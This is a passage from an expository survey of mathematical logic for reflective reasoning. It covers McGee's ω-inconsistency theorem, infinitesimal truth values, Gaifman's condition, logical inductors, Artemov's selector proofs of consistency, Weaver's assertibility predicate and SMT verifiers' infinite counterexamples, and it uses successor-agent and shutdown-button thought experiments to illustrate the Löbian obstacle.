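Logicians already knew of theories of truth with the same defect. In 1985 Vann McGee proved that a theory containing a little arithmetic is ω-inconsistent if its truth predicate meets four conditions:

- If the theory proves φ, it proves True(φ).
- True(¬φ) implies ¬True(φ).
- True(φ → ψ) and True(φ) imply True(ψ).
- If True(φ(n)) holds for every number n, then True("for every n, φ(n)") holds.

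*A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern, 2018) gives a short proof of the result. A sentence φ is ω-true if φ, True(φ), True(True(φ)) and so on are all true. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to "γ is not ω-true".

1. Suppose γ is ω-true. Then γ is true, and so is the equivalent sentence "γ is not ω-true".
2. By the fourth condition, "γ is ω-true" is true as well, which the second condition forbids.
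3. So γ is not ω-true. The theory has therefore proved γ.
4. By the first condition, it also proves True(γ), True(True(γ)) and so on, one at a time. But by step 3 it proves that somewhere in this endless list there is a failure.

Stern also derives the theorem from Löb's theorem. If we extend the theory with a rule that lets us infer "every n has property F" from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, ω-truth has the three properties of provability, P1 to P3, that Löb's theorem needs. The second condition implies that 0 = 1 is not ω-true, so the extended theory proves "if 0 = 1 is ω-true, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it also proves 0 = 1. The original theory avoids this contradiction only because its proofs are finite. Stern notes that Hannes Leitgeb made basically the same point in 2001.

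McGee's theorem carries over to probability if we replace "true" with "has probability 1". *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) compares two sets of axioms for probabilities of sentences that can mention their own probabilities. Each set gives probability 1 to everything it proves. The first requires only finite additivity and has a standard model. The second also requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities of "0 has F, or 1 has F, ..., or n has F". This requirement is a form of countable additivity for sentences and implies McGee's fourth condition. The second theory is consistent and all its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent.

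However, the finitely additive theory becomes inconsistent if we add the self-knowledge axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". Christiano's P avoids that contradiction because its reflection principle is true of P but is not one of the axioms to which P gives probability 1.

An endless sequence of truth predicates can also lead to ω-inconsistency. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* adapts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, including its condition about ZFC, so that each predicate applies only to sentences about later ones. The essay tests this on Yablo's paradox, a sequence of sentences Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, ..., each of which means that all later ones are false. If Yₙ were true, Yₙ₊₁ would be false, but it would also be true because every sentence after it would be false. The theory therefore refutes each Yₙ individually, yet it also proves that some sentence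 after Y₀ is true, because Y₀ is false. The sentences resemble agents that press a button only if no later agent will. The essay concludes that the theory is unsound even if it is consistent, and so probably not very useful.

### Infinitesimal truth values

Allowing degrees of truth also avoids the liar paradox. In Łukasiewicz's continuum-valued logic, a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. If φ has value v, then ¬φ has value 1 − v, so the liar has value ½. The value of the "strong" conjunction of two sentences is 1 minus the sum of their shortfalls from 1, or 0 if that is negative. If φ has value 0.9, two copies of φ joined in this way have value 0.8, and three have 0.7. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that any finite collection of sentences about their own truth has a consistent assignment of values.

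Greg Restall showed in 1994 that adding arithmetic and a truth predicate to this logic gives an ω-inconsistent theory. Let R be the sentence "for some n, Rₙ is false", where Rₙ is the strong conjunction of n copies of R.

- If R has value 1, so does every Rₙ. None of them is even slightly false, so R has value 0.
- If R has a value below 1, enough copies bring the value of Rₙ down to 0. So R has value 1.

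According to *Infinitesimally False*, an essay that Abram Demski co-wrote, the philosopher Hartry Field considered this theory of truth in some ways the most successful so far but rejected it because of Restall's result. The essay argues that Field gave up too soon and should have added more truth values. If n ranged only from 1 to 9, R could have the value 0.9, because R₉ would have the value 0.1 and "R₉ is false" would have the value 0.9. If n ranges from 1 to H, R's value is 1 − 1/(H + 1). The essay proposes to let H be an infinite number from a nonstandard model, which makes R infinitesimally less than true.

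The essay lists the proposal's weaknesses. "Every number" now covers only numbers up to H, so the theory may no longer contain all of PA. The construction may yield a sequence of theories, each able to define truth only for smaller ones, instead of one theory with its own truth predicate. The logic also cannot express "this sentence has truth value exactly 0", which would still be paradoxical. It can express only approximations, because the value of a compound sentence must vary continuously with the values of its parts.

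### Whether the price is acceptable

One argument for accepting nonstandard models is that no definable probability can completely exclude them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probabilities that treat the numbers as fixed, so that every arithmetical truth gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0. If an arithmetical formula defined such a probability, "φ has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So no program can compute such a probability, even with a halting oracle. An agent with computable probabilities must therefore give some probability to nonstandard models, though this argument, unlike reflection, does not force that probability to be 1.

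A reflective P's errors about its own individual values are also smaller than any positive fraction. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a defender compared this limitation to a familiar one in programming, where computers round decimal numbers, so careful programmers do not rely on two of them being exactly equal.

The comparison fails for statements about infinitely many probabilities. P can be right to any finite precision about each of L₀, L₁, L₂, … and still assign at least 0.99 probability to a press that never happens. Cieśliński and colleagues call the ω-inconsistency of their countably additive theory "almost as bad as full inconsistency". This seems too harsh for questions about ordinary programs, since the theory's mathematical theorems are true. But it is a fair warning for an agent that must predict others who use the same probabilities, and those predictions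 were the reason for wanting a reflective P.

Some alternatives keep the standard numbers but give up something else. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) argues that we cannot simply ban self-referential sentences, because ordinary situations can have the same structure. For example, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if her confidence in being promoted is below ½. One of Campbell-Moore's proposals assigns intervals instead of single probabilities, but "the liar is true or not true" then no longer gets probability 1. Another represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions. A third keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities, but replaces the single interpretation of "probability" with an endless series of revisions, and calling any one of them correct is hard to justify.

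## Learned probabilities and statements about all numbers

The countably additive theory of Cieśliński and colleagues requires the probability that some number has property F to be the limit of its finite cases. Haim Gaifman introduced this condition in 1964. For statements about every number, it becomes

P(every n has F) = lim P(F(0) ∧ F(1) ∧ ... ∧ F(n)) as n → ∞.

A reasoner whose probabilities satisfy this condition can learn a general law from its instances. The condition also determines how much probability goes to certain nonstandard models. But no program can satisfy the condition for all of arithmetic, even in the limit.

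### What Gaifman's condition excludes

A coherent P comes from a probability measure on models. For each n, consider the set of models in which F(0), F(1), ..., F(n) are all true. This set shrinks as n grows, and the models that remain for every n are those in which F is true of every ordinary number. By countable additivity, their total probability is the limit in Gaifman's condition. They include the models in which every number has F and the models in which only infinite numbers violate F. The total probability of the second group is exactly the gap between the two sides of the equation, so P satisfies the condition if and only if this probability is zero for every F.

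For example, let F(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", so that "every n has F" is Con(PA). Suppose a reasoner gives N probability 0.7 and gives the other 0.3 to a single model of T*, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are true in both models, so each has probability 1. Con(PA) has probability only 0.7, because in the model of T* a nonstandard number codes a "proof" of 0 = 1. Checking more numbers will never raise the 0.7, because the reasoner is already sure of every result.

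The condition allows nonstandard models that agree with N on every sentence, but these are harmless because they don't affect the probability of any sentence.

### Priors that can learn general laws

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, studied priors, the probabilities a reasoner starts with, for a form of higher-order logic. They call a model separating if any two functions that have names in the language and differ in the model also differ for some argument that has a name. Ordinary numbers have names. A model in which only nameless infinite numbers violate F is therefore not separating. For languages with countably many symbols, they proved that:

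- P satisfies Gaifman's condition exactly when the non-separating models have total probability zero.
- Some P satisfies Gaifman's condition and also gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model.
- P has both of these properties exactly when it can confirm every general law that has a separating model. To confirm a law means that its probability, given its first n instances, tends to 1 as n grows.

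To construct such a P, they list all the sentences that have separating models, choose one such model for each, and give the ith model probability 1/(i(i + 1)), so the probabilities add up to 1. No program can carry out this construction, because none can decide which sentences belong on the list.

The raven problem, a standard example in the theory of induction, shows why a prior needs both properties. Suppose that under the prior, the colors of ravens are independent fair coin flips. However many black ravens the reasoner has seen, the next one is black with probability ½, and "all ravens are black" has probability 0. Suppose instead that the prior assigns probability 1 to there being exactly one raven that is not black, and to that raven's number being infinite. The reasoner then correctly predicts the color of every raven it sees, but "all ravens are black" still has probability 0.

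Hutter and colleagues also had to leave the operator "the only x such that" out of their logic. With it, "the only raven that is not black" would name the infinite number, and Gaifman's condition would no longer exclude the model.

A prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition cannot assign positive probability to every consistent sentence. If it assigns probability 1 to PA, it also assigns probability 1 to each instance of Con(PA), so it must assign probability 0 to ¬Con(PA), even though ¬Con(PA) is consistent with PA.

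### Why no program can approximate such a prior

If a prior satisfies Gaifman's condition and is certain of PA, it is certain of every truth about N. Calculation settles sentences without "every" or "some". If "every n has F" is true, each instance has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the general statement also has probability 1. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, and so does the general statement. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more layers of "every" and "some", one layer at a time. As we saw in the last section, no arithmetical formula defines such probabilities, so no program can compute them or even approximate them in the limit.

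We could ask only for a program that revises its probabilities every day and whose probability for each true Π1 sentence tends to 1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski examined this idea at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that any such program that also has some plausible coherence properties must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

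A diagonal argument shows how this can happen. Let Pₙ(φ) be the program's probability for φ on day n, and suppose it converges for every φ. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "for every m ≥ 1, there is a day n > m on which Pₙ(S) < 1/m".

1. Suppose S is false. Then there is an m such that Pₙ(S) is at least 1/m on every day after day m.
2. This is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1. It implies that S is false, so Pₙ(S) tends to 0, which contradicts step 1.
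3. So S is true. Pₙ(S) therefore falls below 1/m on some day after day m, for every m. Since it converges, its limit is 0.

S has the same form as "it answers every request", so a program that learns every true claim of the form "it never does X" ends up rejecting some true claim of S's form.

A program that learns every true Π1 sentence must assign a limiting probability of zero to some sentence it cannot refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that this conflict arises even if the program's limiting probabilities are coherent only in a very weak sense. If they must be fully coherent, no program can learn every true Π1 sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues kept coherence, computability and nonzero limiting probabilities for sentences the program cannot refute, and gave up Gaifman's condition.

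### A market in sentences

Their method is logical induction, which Demski's learning agent used at Troll Bridge. The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 60 cents on day n means that Pₙ(φ) = 0.6. A slow process also lists theorems as the days pass. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

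Traders buy and sell shares at each day's prices. An efficient trader is a program that produces its trading rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The rule must respond continuously to prices, so a trader cannot buy at 49.9 cents and abruptly switch to selling at 50.

We value a trader's shares on a given day in each "plausible world", which is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published by then true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible at the time, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

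*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) compares this with a market that pays only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in that market would measure provability, so shares in Con(PA) and in ¬Con(PA) would both be worthless. In a logical inductor, exactly one of the two shares is worth $1 in each plausible world, so the sum of their prices must approach $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every process that publishes theorems, there is a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large trader and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the trading rules are continuous. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the criterion as a partial solution to the problem that real reasoners do not know everything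 that follows from what they know.

### What the prices say about consistency

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ), and these limits are coherent. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) explains that a coherent probability distribution that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA expresses uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.

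This uncertainty disappears for questions about any particular finite range of numbers. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to have found them by day n. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For every n, "no contradiction in PA has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" is a theorem of PA, so its probability on day n tends to 1. The same is true for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent.

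The general statement Con(PA) behaves differently. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if PA does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1, and if PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0. The price of φ cannot tend to 0 if PA does not refute φ, because a trader could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but φ is always true in some plausible world, where the total value of the trader's shares would grow without limit.

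P∞(Con(PA)) is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, and the remaining probability is on worlds in which PA is "inconsistent". That remaining probability has a lower bound. If PA does not refute φ, and the shortest program that prints φ has length k, then P∞(φ) is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ for some fixed C > 0. The bound is relatively high for ¬Con(PA) because the sentence is short, but the theorem gives no value for C.

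Together, the worlds that disagree with N about at least one sentence have probability 1. If the set of all truths about N had positive probability, some finite list of true sentences would rule out enough other worlds to leave that set with more than half of the remaining probability. A sentence would then be true exactly when its limiting probability, given that list, was above ½. Because a program approximates the limits, an arithmetical formula can express this condition. That formula would define truth in N, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

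Reflective probabilities also give the standard numbers probability zero, and the sentences to which they assign probability 1 form an ω-inconsistent theory. A logical inductor over PA avoids the ω-inconsistency because it assigns limiting probability 1 only to theorems of PA, which are all true. Every world with a share of the probability includes some false sentence, but no false sentence is common to all of them.

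Conditioning on Con(PA) removes the uncertainty about it, but the result is a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA), which has the same uncertainty about the consistency of that theory. Garrabrant and colleagues see this uncertainty as an advantage, because it lets us condition on any statement that is consistent with PA.

With other methods, the probability of an undecidable sentence may never settle. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers reasoners who condition on each new theorem. For such a reasoner, a proof of "A implies B" makes A less likely and B more likely. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove can therefore lower the probability of a sentence by proving that it implies many others, or raise it by proving that many others imply it.

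*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution. It draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a positive chance, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic. Nobody can manipulate the resulting probabilities in this way, and they converge to coherent ones.

### Bets with and without a deadline

The program described earlier searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and presses a shutdown button if it finds one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program never halts, then for every computable f, the probability on day n that it halts within f(n) steps tends to 0. An agent that bets on whether the program will press the button by a given deadline will therefore eventually bet well.

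But the theorem gives no day by which this happens. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if we replaced all of its prices on day 23 with zeros.

An agent whose goal has no deadline can make the wrong choice even in the long run. Suppose P∞(Con(PA)) is 0.7 and the agent wants the button pressed eventually. It can start the search program or send a robot that has a 20% chance of pressing the button within an hour. The agent assigns the search program a 30% chance of success and so prefers it, although the program's real chance is zero. As before, watching the search will not correct the mistake.

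The opposite error affects goals such as "this system never fails". When a system would fail only if PA is inconsistent, the agent gives it a 70% chance of never failing, so the agent would rather have a system with a real 20% chance of failing.

### Trust in later prices

Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned today that its probability for φ on some later day would be above p, its probability for φ today would be at least about p. More exactly, this holds for sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, with an error that tends to 0. This resembles the inference from "my successor will prove φ" to φ, which Löb's theorem blocks for a parent agent, but with high probability in place of proof.

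Self-referential sentences make it necessary to blur the condition "above p" slightly. Let φ be "the inductor's probability for this sentence on that later day will be below ½". If the inductor learned that this probability would be exactly ½, it should reject φ. If it learned only that the probability would be extremely close to ½, it would give φ a probability of about ½.

Self-trust of this kind does not solve the problem of the button that every agent leaves to the next. Let Lₙ be "some agent after agent n presses the button", and suppose that agent n presses it unless Pₙ(Lₙ) is at least 0.99. The theorem about sequences of theorems determines what happens:

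1. Suppose infinitely many agents press the button. Then every Lₙ is true. PA can prove each one by calculating the prices that a later agent sees.
2. A program can quickly write down L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, so Pₙ(Lₙ) tends to 1. From some day on it is at least 0.99, and nobody presses the button, contrary to our assumption.
3. So only finitely many agents press the button. Every agent from the last of these onward is either that last agent or one who waits, and all those who wait are at least 99% sure, wrongly, that a later agent will press it.

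Here the worlds that contain infinite numbers get almost all the probability, because only an agent whose number is infinite could still press the button. Some early agents may press it before the prices reflect the pattern. That is enough if the button needs only one press, but not if someone must keep pressing it from time to time.

A deadline solves the problem. Suppose agent n waits only if it is at least 99% sure that one of the next n agents will press the button. If only finitely many agents ever pressed it, this prediction would be false from some day on. PA could refute it by calculation, so the agents' probability for it would tend to 0 and they would start pressing again. Infinitely many agents therefore press the button.

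## Self-trust without a single consistency sentence (2013–2026)

So far, "T is consistent" has meant the single sentence Con(T), which a consistent T of the usual kind cannot prove. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that Con(T) is stronger than consistency requires. Con(PA) is false in some nonstandard models, but only because an infinite number in those models codes a "proof" of 0 = 1. Nobody could write out such a proof, so Artemov considers it irrelevant to whether PA is consistent.

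Artemov's alternative first appeared in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). It treats consistency as a scheme, an infinite list of separate sentences: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", "1 does not", "2 does not", and so on. Each sentence is about one ordinary number, and PA proves it by calculation. It is less obvious what would count as a proof in PA of the whole list.

According to Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, a proof of a scheme F(0), F(1), F(2), ... has two parts. The selector is a program s that turns any number n into a PA proof of F(n). The verifier is an ordinary PA proof of the sentence

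for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof of F(x).

Artemov traces the idea to David Hilbert, who wanted a consistency proof to consist of an operation on formal proofs and a demonstration that the operation always succeeds. Textbooks also tacitly use selector proofs. For example, the principle of complete induction says that a property holds for every number if it holds for each number whose predecessors all have it. No single sentence of PA states this for all formulas, so textbooks give a method for proving it for any given formula.

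### How the selector for PA works

The natural argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true, its rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot express this argument, because by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. But for each k there is a formula Trₖ that defines truth for sentences with at most k alternating layers of "every" and "some". Given a number d that codes a PA proof, Artemov's selector works as follows:

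1. It finds a k large enough for every line of the proof.
2. It builds a PA proof that every line satisfies Trₖ, because the axioms used do and the rules of inference preserve this property.
3. It adds a PA proof that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₖ.
4. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of d.

If d does not code a proof, a calculation shows that it does not. PA can prove that the recipe works for every d, and this proof supplies the verifier.

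The result does not prove Con(PA). To get from "for every x, PA proves F(x)" to "for every x, F(x)", PA would need an added principle that whatever it proves is true. In a model of T*, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), some infinite number c codes a "proof" of 0 = 1. The selector still produces a "proof" s(c) that c does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but s(c) is also infinite, so it is not an actual proof.

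Artemov explains in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) that larger values of k require more of PA's induction axioms, so no finite list of axioms is enough for all the selector's proofs. Gadsby showed in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) that if PA could prove that some finite list was enough, it would also prove "for every x, F(x)", because PA proves the soundness of each finite part of itself. Gödel's second theorem therefore rules out only those selector proofs of consistency that stay within a finite part of PA.

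### Every instance true and the general sentence false

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to other theories, including the set theory ZF. Given a proof d in a theory T, the selector lists the finitely many axioms that d uses. It then builds a proof in T that these axioms are consistent, and therefore that d does not prove 0 = 1. This works for any T with a mechanical way to prove the consistency of each of its finite parts.

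Grobner also describes a model in which every instance of the scheme is true but the sentence Con(T) is false. If T is consistent, any model of T + ¬Con(T) has this property, for example a model of T* when T is PA.

Grobner concludes that a theory can treat all proofs uniformly without proving a general sentence about them. One procedure can produce a proof for every instance and check the axioms that each alleged contradiction uses. Gödel's theorem rules out only the further step of combining these results into a proof of the single sentence Con(T). Grobner does not regard selector proofs as a challenge to the theorem. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, goes further and concludes that formal systems face no logical barrier to verifying themselves, and that one supposed obstacle to self-verifying AI is gone.

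### Whether a proof of the scheme is a proof of consistency

A much simpler selector gives reason for doubt. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a PA proof of that fact. If x does, the selector extends the coded proof to a PA proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, which is possible because a contradiction implies everything. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, and it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent.

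Artemov calls the output in the second case a fake proof. Artemov thinks a genuine consistency proof also needs an ordinary mathematical argument that the selector formalizes, such as the one about Trₖ. To the objection that this brings in an informal judgment, Artemov replies that defenders of the usual view need one too, to prefer Con(PA) to contrived substitutes that PA can prove. This is a fair reply, but it means that readers are persuaded by the informal argument, which assumes PA's axioms, so anyone who doubts the axioms has the same reason to doubt the argument.

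Gadsby's paper also contains a theorem that shows how little the formal part adds. If a machine can check F, then PA has a selector proof of the scheme exactly when PA proves "if Con(PA), then for every x, F(x)". When F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", the statement PA must prove becomes "if Con(PA), then Con(PA)", which is trivial. The theorem also explains why PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019.

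Artemov argues separately that the scheme is the right way to express consistency. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025), he shows that the scheme is equivalent to consistency and that PA can formalize the proof. But the formalized proof shows the equivalence of two single sentences, Con(PA) and "every sentence in the scheme is true", and PA can prove neither. Asserting the whole scheme at once within PA amounts to asserting Con(PA).

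Artemov's construction works for every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, so the theory T* has a selector proof of its own consistency even though it proves ¬Con(T*). Each instance of the consistency claim is true because T* is consistent, but T* can still prove that a program halts when it never does.

A selector proof of soundness would not help either. For every number n and sentence A, T* proves "if n codes a proof of A in T*, then A". If n codes such a proof, T* proves A, and the conditional follows. Otherwise, T* proves the conditional by calculating that n does not code a proof of A. A single selector supplies the proofs for every n and A, even when A is false.

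### Judging a successor by proofs it has not yet found

To approve a successor that acts only on PA proofs, a parent needs to know in advance that every proof the successor might find has a true conclusion. A selector proof shows only that PA can prove this for each proof separately.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) had already described this problem. A machine may establish that it can prove F(n) for every n and still be unable to prove "for every n, F(n)". Weaver used the simple selector to show that no consistent theory of the usual kind can always get from the first claim to the second, because it would then prove its own consistency.

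We could instead change the agent's rule so that the agent treats a selector proof of a scheme like a proof of the general statement. For a goal such as "the world is never destroyed", Gadsby's theorem implies that the agent then acts on the theorems of PA + Con(PA). It can approve a successor that relies on ordinary PA proofs. But to approve a successor that follows the new rule, it would need the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which that theory cannot prove. The new rule adds one level of trust but doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Artemov's claim about AI seems too strong for agents that must trust successors in advance.

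### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver's solution adds a predicate "assertible" to the agent's language. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in one fixed theory. The axioms let us infer from A that A is assertible. They also let us infer that "every n has F" is assertible if F(n) is assertible for every n.

Weaver gives up the reverse inference, from "A is assertible" to A. Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences that mention assertibility. To see why the reverse inference is dangerous, let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, then it is assertible by the first axiom, but also not assertible, so L is false. Now suppose we could infer L from "L is assertible". Then if L were assertible, L would be true, and so L would not be assertible. Therefore L is not assertible. But that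 is equivalent to L, which contradicts the result that L is false.

Let S be a theory that contains PA, and let S⁺ be S plus the assertibility axioms and an axiom that makes all the others assertible. Weaver shows by induction on the lines of a proof that S⁺ proves "every theorem of S⁺ is assertible". S⁺ also proves that Con(S⁺) is assertible. By the simple selector, S⁺ proves each instance of its consistency scheme, so each instance is assertible, and the axiom about "every" combines the instances into Con(S⁺).

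An agent can use these results if it follows the rule that "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits. When an assistant reports that it has proved A in S⁺, the agent can act without seeing the proof. The agent can't get the same benefit by deleting "PA proves" from its theorems. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", but deleting the phrase leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

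If S is sound, S⁺ never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. The consistency of S does not guarantee this. If S is T*, then S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in S⁺, so it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and hence that every sentence is. An agent that followed Weaver's rule could then justify any action. An agent that used T* without the rule would at least be right whenever it proved that something never happens.

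Successors that act on their own are harder to approve than assistants that only report theorems. For such successors, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Agent i may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."). If agent 1 builds agent 2 and knows that agent 2 will act, then agent 2's rule requires a proof that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. Agent 1's trust in that proof adds one more layer, giving κ₂ + 1 = κ₁.

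Ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever, so every κᵢ is infinite in every model of these axioms. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard but thinks this is probably unavoidable, and assumes without proof that the earlier soundness result still applies. The scheme also permits the failure in the button story, because building the next agent counts as acting. Every agent in an endless line can build its successor and leave the goal to the others.

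### Belief without introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from logics of knowledge and belief. In standard versions of these logics, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. This axiom, called positive introspection, corresponds to property P3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs. Another standard axiom is that the agent never believes a contradiction. Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent does believe one.

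Ahrenbach proposes two logics that give up positive introspection but keep the axioms that beliefs are consistent and that whatever an agent knows is true. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes φ never believes that it does not know φ. In the weaker one, such an agent never knows that it does not know φ.

Ahrenbach proves both logics sound for certain structures of possible worlds. The result does not concern arithmetic or cover self-referential sentences, which make both logics inconsistent. An example is a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

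1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D.
2. Therefore the agent does not know D. Since D is equivalent to this, the logic has proved D.
3. By a rule of both logics, the agent knows everything the logic proves. So the agent knows D, which contradicts step 2.

Philosophers call this the knower paradox. We can avoid it by dropping knowledge and keeping only belief without positive introspection. For example, we can interpret "the agent believes φ" as "φ has probability 1" in the finitely additive theory of Cieśliński and colleagues, which has a standard model. But if the agent must also believe "every n has F" whenever it believes F(n) for each n, McGee's theorem applies and the theory becomes ω-inconsistent.

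Even a consistent logic of this kind would not let a parent infer φ from its successor's belief in φ. Ahrenbach also leaves open whether agents that use the two logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Trust held outside the system

Another proposal leaves the agent's logic unchanged and keeps the agent's trust in that logic outside the logic itself. Anyone who applies a logic to the world already relies on it without proof that it is sound, much as a chess program follows its rules without containing a statement that they are correct. The agent could therefore believe, outside the logic, that what the logic proves is true of the world, and accept valid proofs from any source.

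Critics ask how the agent would use this belief. If the agent adds it as an axiom, the result is a stronger logic that supports trust in the old logic but not in itself. If the belief only lets the agent accept proofs it has seen, the agent can use a theorem prover but cannot prove that an independent successor is safe. Defenders answer that no agent can prove itself safe either, so it is unreasonable to demand such a proof for others.

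That answer is reasonable, but it changes the design, because the agent no longer requires a proof before it delegates. It still gives up no inference within its logic. Its designers could build the same proof checker into every successor and let each successor search for proofs by any method. If the shared logic is sound, every conclusion that passes the checker is true of the ordinary numbers, and the agents' theories never get weaker. However, an agent that trusts its successors without proof may still leave pressing the button to them.

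If the shared logic is T*, the outside belief is false. Defenders suggest that agents treat soundness as a hypothesis and revise it when their conclusions fail in practice. This would expose many bad axioms, but not T*'s false claims that programs halt, because no observation contradicts them.

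## Automatic verifiers and counterexamples that contain infinite numbers

The theory T* proves that things happen when they never do. Users of automatic verifiers more often have the opposite problem. A program behaves correctly in every real run, but the verifier cannot prove this because its axioms also have a model with infinite numbers in which the program misbehaves. Németi's copying program was an early example, and modern tools have the same problem with linked lists and network protocols.

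### How a verifier turns a program into formulas

Many of these tools check one step of the program at a time. An engineer supplies an invariant, and the tool generates a first-order formula describing a step that starts with the invariant true and ends with it false. An SMT solver, a program that searches for ways to make formulas true, then looks for a model of this formula. If no model exists, no step can break the invariant. If the solver finds a model, the engineer gets a state and a step as a counterexample.

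A solver's counterexample may contain a state that the program can never reach. Suppose computers in a ring elect a leader. Each sends its ID to its neighbor, passes on any ID it receives that is higher than its own, and drops any lower one. A computer that gets its own ID back becomes the leader. The solver might propose a state in which an ID is about to return to its owner even though another computer has a higher one. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026) excludes this state with the invariant that an ID in transit is higher than the IDs of all the computers it has passed. Finding this invariant takes thought, and the counterexample gives no clear guidance.

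That counterexample is at least finite, so the solver can display it. By the completeness theorem, every first-order formula has either a refutation or a model, but solvers can usually find only refutations and finite models. If all the models are infinite, the solver runs until it times out or answers "unknown". In *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023), Parsert, Brown and colleagues report that leading solvers fail even on very small problems of this kind.

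### The Echo Machine

In *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack*, Elad, Padon and Shoham (2023) use the Echo Machine, a simple device that works in rounds, to explain the problem. In the start round, the machine reads a value and echoes it. In any later round, it can echo a value from an earlier round. The goal is to prove that all echoed values are the same.

This property is not enough as an invariant. If the machine has echoed 1 in a later round but nothing in the start round, it could still echo 2 in the start round. Solvers find this finite counterexample. The engineer therefore adds a second invariant: if the machine has echoed a value in a round after the start, it has also echoed that value in an earlier round. For real rounds this is enough, because repeatedly going back to an earlier round eventually leads to the start.

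The solver, however, does not know that rounds are ordinary numbers. Solvers get stuck on this problem if the rounds are integers, so the tool describes them only as an ordered collection with a first element. That description also fits a start round followed by an endless descending chain:

start < ... < r − 2 < r − 1 < r.

Suppose the machine has echoed 1 in every round of the chain and nothing in the start round. Both invariants are true, since every round in the chain has an earlier one in which the machine echoed 1. But the machine can now echo 2 in the start round, which breaks the first invariant.

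Adding one instance of induction as an axiom removes the counterexample: "if the machine has echoed a value, there is an earliest round in which it did so." By the second invariant, that round can only be the start round. With this axiom, existing solvers complete the proof.

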